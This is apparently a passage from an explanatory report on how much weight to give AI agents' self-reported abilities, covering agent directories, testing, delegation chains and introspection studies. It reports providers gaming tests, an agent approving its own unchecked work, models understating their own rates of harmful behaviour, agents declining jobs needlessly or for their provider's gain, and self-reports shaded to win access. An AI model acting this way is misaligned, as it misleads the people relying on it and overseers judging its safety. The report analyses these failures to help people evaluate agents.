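Choosing agents by their claimed quality can do worse than choosing at random, depending on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied the share of exaggerators, the size of the exaggeration and the number of agents, in 36 combinations. Choosing by claimed quality did worse than random choice in 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. With few exaggerators or small exaggerations, it could beat random choice. Nobody knows how common or how large exaggeration is in real directories,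 so the 10 in 36 isn't an estimate of how often claims mislead buyers there.

Prakash also ran a small test with real models, using Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Prakash assigned the restricted copy the highest claimed score, .95, with .85 for Sonnet and .80 for ordinary Haiku. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing the model with the highest claimed score always selected the restricted copy, which averaged 8.90 out of 10. Choosing at random averaged 9.30.

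This is weak confirmation. Prakash deliberately included the agent that exaggerated its skills, and the gap totals four points over ten tasks. Attested choice, which always selected Sonnet, averaged 9.30, the same as random choice. If random choice had used the three models equally often on equally hard tasks, ordinary Haiku would have needed to average 9.7, higher than Sonnet, supposedly the best model. The judge was also Claude Sonnet, so it graded its own answers in the attested condition.

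Prakash seems right to propose that a score carry a label showing where it came from. The labels separate scores the agent claims, scores the calling system has observed in past work, scores a trusted party has attested, and scores from an outside benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A claimed .95 for reasoning would count for less than a benchmarked .85, and a benchmark for writing code would not support a claim about creative writing.

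However, a provider that invents a score can also invent the label. The label helps only if the tester signs the result and the buyer can check that signature. Prakash leaves the design of such a system to future work.

### A market for lemons

Mittal argues that unverified listings mislead individual buyers and also take away the reason to offer a reliable agent. The argument comes from economist George Akerlof's 1970 article about used cars, in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't.

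Suppose half the agents in a directory get 90% of contract summaries right and the other half get 50% right. A correct summary is worth $10 to a buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. The listings look alike, so buyers will pay at most $7 per summary, the average value. If a 90% agent costs $8 per summary to run, its provider loses money and leaves. Only the 50% agents remain, and the price falls to $5.

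A reliable provider can also stay in the directory and cut its costs. Reliability may require a larger model, careful instructions and a lot of testing. If the listing looks the same without them, the provider earns nothing extra by paying for them.

Even in Mittal's own analysis, the market doesn't collapse if the average price still covers reliable providers' costs, because those providers stay. In the example, they would stay if a summary cost them $6 instead of $8, but buyers would get a wrong summary three times in ten.

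The basic argument also leaves out that buyers can learn from experience. The user with the broken login service will soon know whether people can log in again, and can return to the provider that fixed it. But a wrong summary of who must compensate whom may go unnoticed until a lawsuit. Mittal's argument is therefore most convincing for work that buyers can't easily judge even after they receive it.

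### Signals, tests and reputation

Economists have studied three remedies for this kind of market, and Mittal adapts each to agents. The adaptations would add optional information to existing cards, so nobody would have to retrain a model or replace A2A.

A costly signal is a claim that a good provider can make and a bad one can't. "94% accurate" isn't one, because any provider can write it. Mittal suggests that an agent should instead publish an entry stating, for example, that it summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time. The entry would name the benchmark, its size and its date, identify the version behind the result, warn that accuracy falls for long documents, and expire after thirty days. The evidence is the most important part, because a weak provider can copy a number more easily than it can produce a test record that others can reproduce.

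Buyers can also test agents themselves by sending a task whose answer they already know. Mittal says this takes one extra request for each new pairing of provider and task, but one task is weak evidence. Mittal's simulation uses two kinds of agent, one right 92% of the time and the other 55%. If both kinds are equally common, an agent that passes one test has a 63% chance of being the better kind, up from 50%. If it passes five out of five, the chance is 93%, but a buyer who insists on a perfect score will turn away about a third of the better agents. The tests also have to look like ordinary jobs, or a provider could recognise them and use a better model just for those.

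Few buyers will want to properly validate every agent they consider. An independent tester can validate each agent once and issue a signed result that all buyers can use.

Reputation, the third remedy, makes a provider pay later for overclaiming now. Mittal gives a rough formula for the future income that an overclaiming provider can expect to lose:

expected loss = [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × p × g

Suppose a provider gains g by overclaiming in one period, buyers have a chance p of catching it in any given period, and the provider values income in the next period at δ times income now. If δ is 0.9, the expected loss is 9 × p × g, which is more than g only if p is above about 11%. Buyers might easily catch false claims that often for login repairs, but not for contract summaries that nobody rereads. A provider that can close its account and come back under a new name loses almost nothing when it is caught.

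Reputation also depends on an honest record of results. Under A2A, an agent's task ends with a status such as completed, failed or rejected, and the specification defines "completed" as finished successfully. But the agent's own side reports this status, so a directory that ranked agents by their share of completed tasks would be relying on another self-report. The record should come from buyers who have checked the work, though some apparent buyers may be fake accounts praising their owner's agent.

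### When overclaiming stops paying

All three remedies are meant to make overclaiming cost more than it gains. In its simplest form, Mittal's condition is

c > g

where g is the gain from passing as reliable and c is the cost of keeping up the pretence. The appendix to the paper adds the honest provider's cost of proving its ability, h. (Mittal writes this as c with a subscript H.) With c now standing for the extra cost that a weak provider faces on top of h, buyers can tell the two apart if

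h ≤ g and h + c > g

Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $1,000 a month and an honest provider spends $300 a month on testing. A weak provider will also pay to look reliable unless doing so costs it over $700 a month more than the honest provider spends. Those extra costs could include building a special system to pass the test or losing customers who discover that the provider is unreliable. If testing costs $1,200 a month, even reliable providers won't pay for it, however accurate the test is, and buyers will again have only unsupported listings to compare.

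Mittal proves that the condition works within a theoretical model, but takes no new measurements of real agents. The accompanying simulation never queries a language model, and Mittal says that it can only illustrate the proofs. Mittal cites benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that agents often make confident mistakes, but these are too old to show how often current agents do.

The model also assumes that each provider knows how reliable its agent is and decides whether to lie, but Mittal describes the typical overclaim as sincere but mistaken. A penalty can't deter a provider that doesn't know it is overclaiming. Tests look like a better remedy for honest mistakes, because an agent that can't do the job will tend to fail whatever its provider believes.

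### When the tester is wrong or the model changes

Buyers who rely on an outside tester have to trust the tester instead of the provider. A provider might bribe a tester or choose a lenient one. Mittal's main answer is that testers should publish a full record of each test, so that anyone can re-run it and possibly expose an invented result. Testers could also put down a deposit that they lose if a repeat of the test contradicts them. Buyers would compare each tester's predictions with how the agents later performed, and those who trusted no tester could go back to running their own checks.

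These safeguards are better at catching invented results than selective ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all login faults, and its provider sends it to ten honest testers, who each use 20 faults, then publishes only the best result. That result has a 76% chance of being at least 13 out of 20, which would let the listing truthfully report an independent score of 65% or more. A buyer can guard against this by asking for every test the agent has taken, but has no easy way to know whether the list is complete.

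Anyone can re-run a public benchmark, but a model may have seen its answers in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. A private set of tasks avoids this, but outsiders can't repeat the test, so buyers have to trust the tester's result. A tester could keep the tasks secret during the test and publish them afterwards, but it would then need new tasks every time.

Even an accurate test result may no longer apply once the provider replaces the model behind the listing. Mittal proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and trigger a new test. This works only for changes the provider announces, because the provider writes the version number. The thirty-day limit on claims helps here, since it forces a new test even when a change goes unannounced. Between tests, a buyer can check the agent by occasionally slipping in a task with a known answer.

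### When agents hire other agents

An agent that wins a job may pass parts of it on. In Mittal's example, a planning agent asks a first agent to extract the obligations from a contract. That agent has a second one summarise the clauses, and the second has a third sort out the cross-references. Each of the three is right 85% of the time. If the final answer is correct only when all three are right, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

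.85 × .85 × .85 = .61

Every card in the chain could truthfully advertise 85%, and the user would still get a wrong answer about four times in ten.

Independence is a strong assumption, because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. The chain is right 85% of the time if all three agents fail on the same contracts, but only 55% of the time if no two ever fail on the same one. Shared errors make a chain more reliable than multiplying the agents' accuracy rates suggests, but they also make it harder for one agent to catch another's mistakes.

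If a check catches and corrects half of the errors at every step, each agent's effective success rate rises from 85% to 92.5%, and the chain's rises from 61% to 79%. This gain depends on correcting errors as well as catching them. A check that only detects a mistake stops the user from relying on a wrong summary but doesn't supply a right one.

A buyer often can't see whether an agent passes work on to other agents. The standard agent card has no field for this, and A2A is designed to hide an agent's internal workings from the agents that hire it. So a success rate is useful to the buyer only if it comes from a test of the whole service, including any other agents it uses.

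### A checklist for reading a listing

A standard A2A card has no dedicated field for test results. A provider can put them in the skill description or in the documentation the card links to, and a buyer can ask for whatever is missing.

| Question | A useful answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | A named tester with no stake in the sale, and a record that others can check | The provider alone, or a tester the provider won't name |
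| On what? | Jobs like the buyer's, with a stated rule for success | "Coding" in general, or public tasks the model may have seen |
| When? | A recent date, with an expiry date for the claim | No date |
| On which version? | The model, instructions, tools and any other agents now in use | A version number that the provider can leave unchanged |
| With how many tasks? | The number attempted and the number that succeeded | A percentage on its own |

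The number of tasks matters because a high percentage can come from a small test. An agent that fixes 9 of 10 faults and one that fixes 90 of 100 can both advertise 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100% for the first and from 82% to 95% for the second.

Suppose the user finds two listings for login repair. One gives only a "98% success rate". According to the other, a named testing company tested version 2.1.0 of the agent last month on 100 faults from existing login services, and the agent fixed 81. The second listing has the lower number but is much better evidence, because the user can contact the testing company, look at the faults and find out whether version 2.1.0 is still running on the same model.

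## How much weight to give a self-report

A user who has already tested an agent may not need its self-report. The self-report deserves weight only if it improves on the prediction the user could make without it. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity and can calculate it from three correlations.

### What a self-report adds to a test

Suppose two measures have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate r₁₂ with each other. The best weighted combination of the two has a validity of

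R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)]

For example, if a work sample correlates .33 with performance and a self-report correlates .26 (the human averages for work samples and self-assessed vocational skills), and the two correlate .30 with each other, their combined correlation with performance, R, is about .37. Adding the self-report to the work sample would raise the chance of picking the better of two candidates from about 61% to 62%, or one more correct choice in every seventy.

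This is only an illustration. The .30 is an assumption, and the other two figures come from different literatures that measured different outcomes.

How much a self-report adds to a test depends mostly on how strongly the two correlate. If they were uncorrelated, the multiple correlation (R) would be .42. If they correlated .60, it would be .34. At .79, the self-report would add nothing, because it would only be a noisier version of the test. Applicants' self-ratings are also less valid than .26. With a validity of .19 and the original correlation of .30 between the two measures, R would again be only .34.

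The weight an agent's self-report deserves also depends on how much it adds to what anyone could predict from the task and the agent's record. An agent might accurately forecast a 95% chance of success at correcting a spelling error and a 40% chance at rewriting the payment system, but most people who read the two requests would make similar forecasts. The agent's forecasts add evidence only if they reflect information about its ability that an outsider doesn't have.

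### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

Under the standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model has what researchers call privileged access only if it judges itself more accurately than another model with the same information does. In the paper's experiment, models read a sentence and judged the temperature used to generate it. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The models did no better on their own sentences than on other models', according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work.

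Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the same standard to ability. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of the two models would answer exam questions correctly, using about 10,000 past results from the model being predicted. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw that model's answer. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

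| Predictor | Llama's success, question only | Llama's success, with its answer | Qwen's success, question only | Qwen's success, with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | .75 | .79 | .73 | .78 |
| Qwen | .75 | .88 | .76 | .84 |

Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen's answers, but it was also better at predicting Llama's. Its advantage therefore looks like general knowledge, since a model that can answer a question correctly can also identify another model's wrong answer.

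Xiao and colleagues also report that, given only the question, Llama was right about whether it would answer correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about whether Llama would 78.2% of the time. Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well.

Training could have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five smaller, untrained models. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and it predicted each of the other four better than it predicted itself.

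In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer questions from six collections, and accepted only a yes or a no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting then looked at questions where one model answered that it could solve the problem and another answered that it couldn't. If these self-reports reflected each model's particular strengths, the model that answered yes should have done better. It did better only slightly more often than chance, and even that advantage disappeared after they accounted for some models being better overall. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because models that reason before replying had tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.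 A user may welcome a forecast made that way, but for a long job it would take nearly as much work as the job itself.

The most direct measurement of incremental validity comes from research on how models behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict their own behavior on nine tests, most of which covered conduct such as giving in to pressure or breaking a company's rules.

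| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | .28 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Blandfort and Pawar calculated how much each self-report added to what the other models' behavior already predicted, using a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing that prediction. For self-reports based on a description, it was .04, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. For self-reports based on the exact questions, it was .12, with an interval from .05 to .20. Seeing the exact questions therefore made self-reports somewhat informative, but this need not reflect self-knowledge, since a model may notice features of the questions that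 would affect any model's behavior.

One of the nine tests measured ability, using success rates in different exam subjects. Other models' results predicted a model's own results with a correlation of .83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the model, so there was almost nothing model-specific for a self-report to reveal. The newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves about as poorly as the smaller models, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

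### The evidence for limited self-access

Success rates for whole subjects can hide differences on single questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge at the level of single questions. They recorded the internal activity of three small models as each read a question, then trained simple classifiers on that activity to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full sets of questions, another model's activity usually predicted a model's success about as well as the model's own activity did.

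Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models explained this. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A classifier that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would succeed would therefore also be correct about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, without any information about Llama.

They then scored the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. In mathematics it still had no advantage. This is fairly good evidence that models hold some private information about which facts they can recall. But the classifiers read that information from the model's internal activity, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would report it if asked.

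The best-known evidence for self-access is *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict small features of their own replies, such as the second letter or whether a number would be odd or even. It then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted these features correctly for its own replies 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama's replies 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, and more training data did not close the gap.

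Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its reply and then reads off the feature it was asked about, such as the second letter. That would explain why self-prediction failed for long replies. Models could not predict the length of a reply, the name of a story's main character or whether a film review would be favourable. Predicting how an hour-long agent task will go is much more like predicting the story than predicting the second letter. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when questioned. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

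The cause of the advantage on short replies is also disputed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a model's access to the concepts it has learned, and does not treat it as proof that the model is aware of its own processing. A rival view is that models predict similar models well, and a model is most similar to itself. The dispute hardly matters to someone hiring an agent, since either cause would make the forecast useful if the advantage extended to real work.

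Studies of whether models can explain their own behavior are divided too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families did. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and each was as accurate about the other as the other was about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

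*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's skill at reading its input for self-knowledge. In earlier studies, models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal activity, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input text predicted the labels equally well.

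Two further studies suggest that models have useful information about their own success, though neither made the comparison that would show it is private. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models they tested, rate how hard each question was. On the standard questions, the models' ratings of their own effort, ability and confidence mostly still predicted success after controlling for Opus's difficulty ratings. On the hard questions, ability ratings still predicted success for most models in every version of this analysis, but effort and confidence ratings each did so for only six of the 12 models in at least one version. Opus's ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, so some of the remaining predictive power may reflect difficulty that Opus missed.

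*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tested models' self-knowledge through their choices rather than their self-reports. To maximize their team's score, models chose whether to answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate. Each model had already answered the same questions, and the correlation between its choices and its earlier results was at most .32. Most models did better than chance, but part of the correlation came from surface cues such as the length of the question.

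So models probably have some private information about their short factual answers, but express little or none about longer work. None of these studies asked both an agent and an outside model to forecast the agent's success at an hour-long job. Until one does, it is safest to assume that an agent's forecast mainly reflects how hard the job looks and how confident the model usually is.

### What a yes and a no are worth

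Even so, a report that contains no private knowledge can help a user who has little else to go on. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of jobs of a certain kind, and that it says beforehand that it can do 90% of the jobs it goes on to complete and 75% of those it goes on to fail.

Of 1,000 such jobs, the agent will succeed at 300 and fail at 700. It says yes to 270 of the 300 and 525 of the 700, so it succeeds at 34% of the jobs it says yes to (270 of 795). It says no to 30 jobs it would have completed and 175 it would have failed, so it would succeed at 15% of the jobs it says no to.

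A user can do the same calculation with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after = odds before × (rate of this answer before successes ÷ rate before failures)

Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of the tasks it is given, and says yes when asked if it can do the task before 90% of its successes and 75% of its failures. The odds of success start at .30 ÷ .70, or .43. A yes multiplies them by .90 ÷ .75, which is only 1.2, and a no multiplies them by .10 ÷ .25, or 0.4. If the user also gives the agent a work sample, which it passes before 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures, a pass multiplies the odds by .80 ÷ .20, or 4.

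| What the user knows | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the success rate | 30% |
| The agent said yes | 34% |
| The agent said no | 15% |
| It passed the work sample | 63% |
| It failed the work sample | 10% |
| It passed and said yes | 67% |
| It passed but said no | 41% |

The last two rows assume that the self-report and the work sample have independent errors. If both mostly reflect how hard the job looks, the self-report adds less evidence than the table suggests.

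A no from the agent changes the chance that it can do the job more than a yes does, because the agent says no less often. Before the user asks, that chance is 30%. The chance after a yes and the chance after a no must average 30% when weighted by how often the agent gives each answer. The agent says yes about four times in five, so a yes can't move the chance far from 30%, and a no moves it further. If the agent said no to most jobs, a yes would change the chance more.

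Whether either answer is worth having depends on what the user would do with it. Suppose a successful job gains the user $90 and a failed one costs $30. Handing over the job pays if the chance of success is above

loss from failure ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure)

which is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. Without asking, the user hands over every job and makes $6 on average. A user who asks, and keeps back the jobs that get a no, makes $8.55 per job considered. All the improvement comes from the noes, because the user would have handed over the other jobs anyway. If a failure cost $60, the cutoff would be 40%. Neither a yes nor a no would then change the decision, but a passed work sample would.

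A no is weaker evidence when the agent or its provider gains by declining. A provider that charges a fixed monthly fee saves money on every job its agent turns down, and one that advertises a success rate may want its agent to avoid difficult jobs. Suppose the agent in the example also declines 40% of all jobs at random. After a yes, the chance of success is still 34%, but after a no it is now 26% instead of 15%, so the user learns little from a no.

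An agent can decline too often even without such an incentive. In the game with a teammate, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on too few. These are old models, but their results show why a user should check how often an agent's refusals are right before treating them as warnings. Checking means occasionally having the agent do a job it has declined.

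### The arguments for ignoring self-reports and for using them

The best argument for ignoring self-reports is that a user can get most of the same information elsewhere, with less bias. Blandfort and Pawar found that models answered more favorably about themselves than about AI agents in general, but that both kinds of answer predicted their behavior equally well. A user could therefore ask a model that isn't being considered for the job how likely a capable agent would be to complete it.

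A record of past results can predict an agent's success better than the agent's own judgment. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the past results of eight models. It then ranked Llama3-70B's right answers above its wrong ones 85% of the time. Llama's own judgments, taken from the probability it gave to the word "yes", did so only 58% of the time. The comparison is unfair as a test of self-knowledge because only Qwen was trained for the task, but a user with a good record can choose between these two kinds of prediction.

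A user who can't train a model can still show an outside model the agent's results on similar past questions. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five such questions with Gemma's answers and results, its AUROC for predicting Gemma's success rose from .73 to .80. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit, so the outside model has to be capable enough to use the examples. Past results also carry over better between agents than between kinds of work. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on eight models' results, and it ranked a ninth model's answers well. But its probabilities were badly off on a new set of questions until they recalibrated it with a small sample of results.

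Giving an agent its own record doesn't help it much in predicting its behavior. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models that saw some of their own past behavior predicted the rest with an average correlation of .19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached .28 with the same information.

The best argument for using self-reports is that they are quick and cheap to get and available for any task, including one that nobody has tried. A work sample for moving a company's accounts to new software might take a week to prepare, while asking the agent to forecast whether it will succeed takes a minute. Even if the forecast only reflects how hard the job looks, it is still useful to a user who can't judge the difficulty.

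An agent may also know things about its situation that an outsider doesn't. In the studies of self-access, the model and the outsider had the same information, but in ordinary use the agent may be able to see that it lacks permission to change a database or that a tool it needs is missing. Another model with the same information could report the same problem, so this isn't introspection. But the agent is often the only one able to notice the problem, which is a good reason to ask it what might go wrong as well as asking for a numerical estimate.

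How much weight to give an agent's forecast depends on whether the user has a record of similar jobs. Someone with a hundred past results can nearly always use them to make a better forecast than the agent's. If the job is of a new kind and there is no record, the user should ask both the agent and an outside model.

### Sorting uses by the cost of being wrong

Users can reasonably act on weaker evidence when a mistake does less harm, so the safest use of self-reports is choosing what to test first. If a company has 200 old faults and can test an agent on 40 of them, the agent's forecasts can show which faults look easy, hard or uncertain, and a poor forecast wastes only one test.

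Moran and Whiting's results suggest that almost any capable model could do this sorting for factual work, since models largely agree about which questions are hard. The user should still pick some tests at random. Otherwise, jobs the agent wrongly considers safe may never get tested.

Relying on an agent to flag the jobs a person should do is riskier. If it flags a job it could have done, a person wastes some time, but if it fails to flag one it can't do, the mistake may reach a customer. In the invented example, a person would receive the 205 jobs the agent said it couldn't do, and the agent would fail 525 of the 795 it kept. A user can safely add a check when an agent says it can't do a job, but shouldn't skip a check because it says it can.

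Better instructions can help some models judge which questions to decline. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave models hard questions and let them decline. DeepSeek V3.2 was right on 38% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 44% of those it answered, and this rose to 53% when it was told to first consider its confidence, the effort required and its ability. The same instruction raised GPT 5.2 mini's accuracy only from 45% to 46%, so users can only tell whether it helps a particular agent by testing it.

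The user can also base the flags on something other than the agent's verdict. On three of the six question sets, Moran and Whiting predicted success better from simple features of the text in which a model reasoned about its confidence than from its final yes or no. With the share of wrong answers limited to 5%, Xiao and colleagues' trained predictor let through 30% more of the questions than Llama's own confidence did.

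Choosing between agents is a worse use of self-reports, because a mistake gives the whole job to the weaker agent and the evidence is weakest there. Moran and Whiting found that when two models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, their disagreement was almost no help in predicting which would do better. A model can even be more confident when it is wrong, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were when Lee had models match written answers to their authors. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but the correlation was only .12. Lee used just three texts, so other tasks may give different results.

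A user choosing between two agents to maintain a login service should give both the same set of past faults and compare how many each fixes. If there is time to test each agent on only one fault, the result is weak evidence, but it doesn't depend on the agents' assessments of themselves. If the agents tie, their forecasts might help the user choose, provided the user has a record of each agent's past forecasts and results and has corrected for its usual overconfidence.

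Granting access or clearing a risk requires much stronger evidence. Suppose an agent asks to change the live login service without review. A good change saves the user $90 of a reviewer's time, while a bad one locks out customers and costs $10,000. By the same formula, the chance of success has to be above 99%. If it starts at 90%, a yes as informative as the one in the earlier example raises it to 92%, and a passed work sample raises it to 97%. Both are below 99%, so the user should keep the review.

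An agent may approve its own work without checking it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edited a web page that had to meet five simple requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The agent kept polishing the page after it met all five. When the agent judged its own edits, it accepted every one without checking them against the requirements. The measured rate of false progress was 50% when the agent judged its own edits and zero when a separate model judged them. On another task, where the measure of success was hidden, the rate with a separate judge was 44%, so relying on another model's verdict instead of the agent's is only safe when that model has access to what counts as success.

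If a user asks whether an agent could get round the login check, or would ever read customers' messages without permission, a no is the answer that wins access. It therefore deserves as much suspicion as a yes from an agent competing for work. Models seem to lean towards the reassuring answer even when nothing depends on it. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' estimates of how often they would do something harmful were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. On a test of misuse, they understated their own measured rate by 42 percentage points.

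If an agent is asked whether it can get round a check, a yes is more useful evidence than a no. The agent may be wrong about what it can do, but a yes counts against giving it access, so the answer is less likely to be an attempt to gain access. The user should withhold access until someone has tested whether the agent can get round the check.
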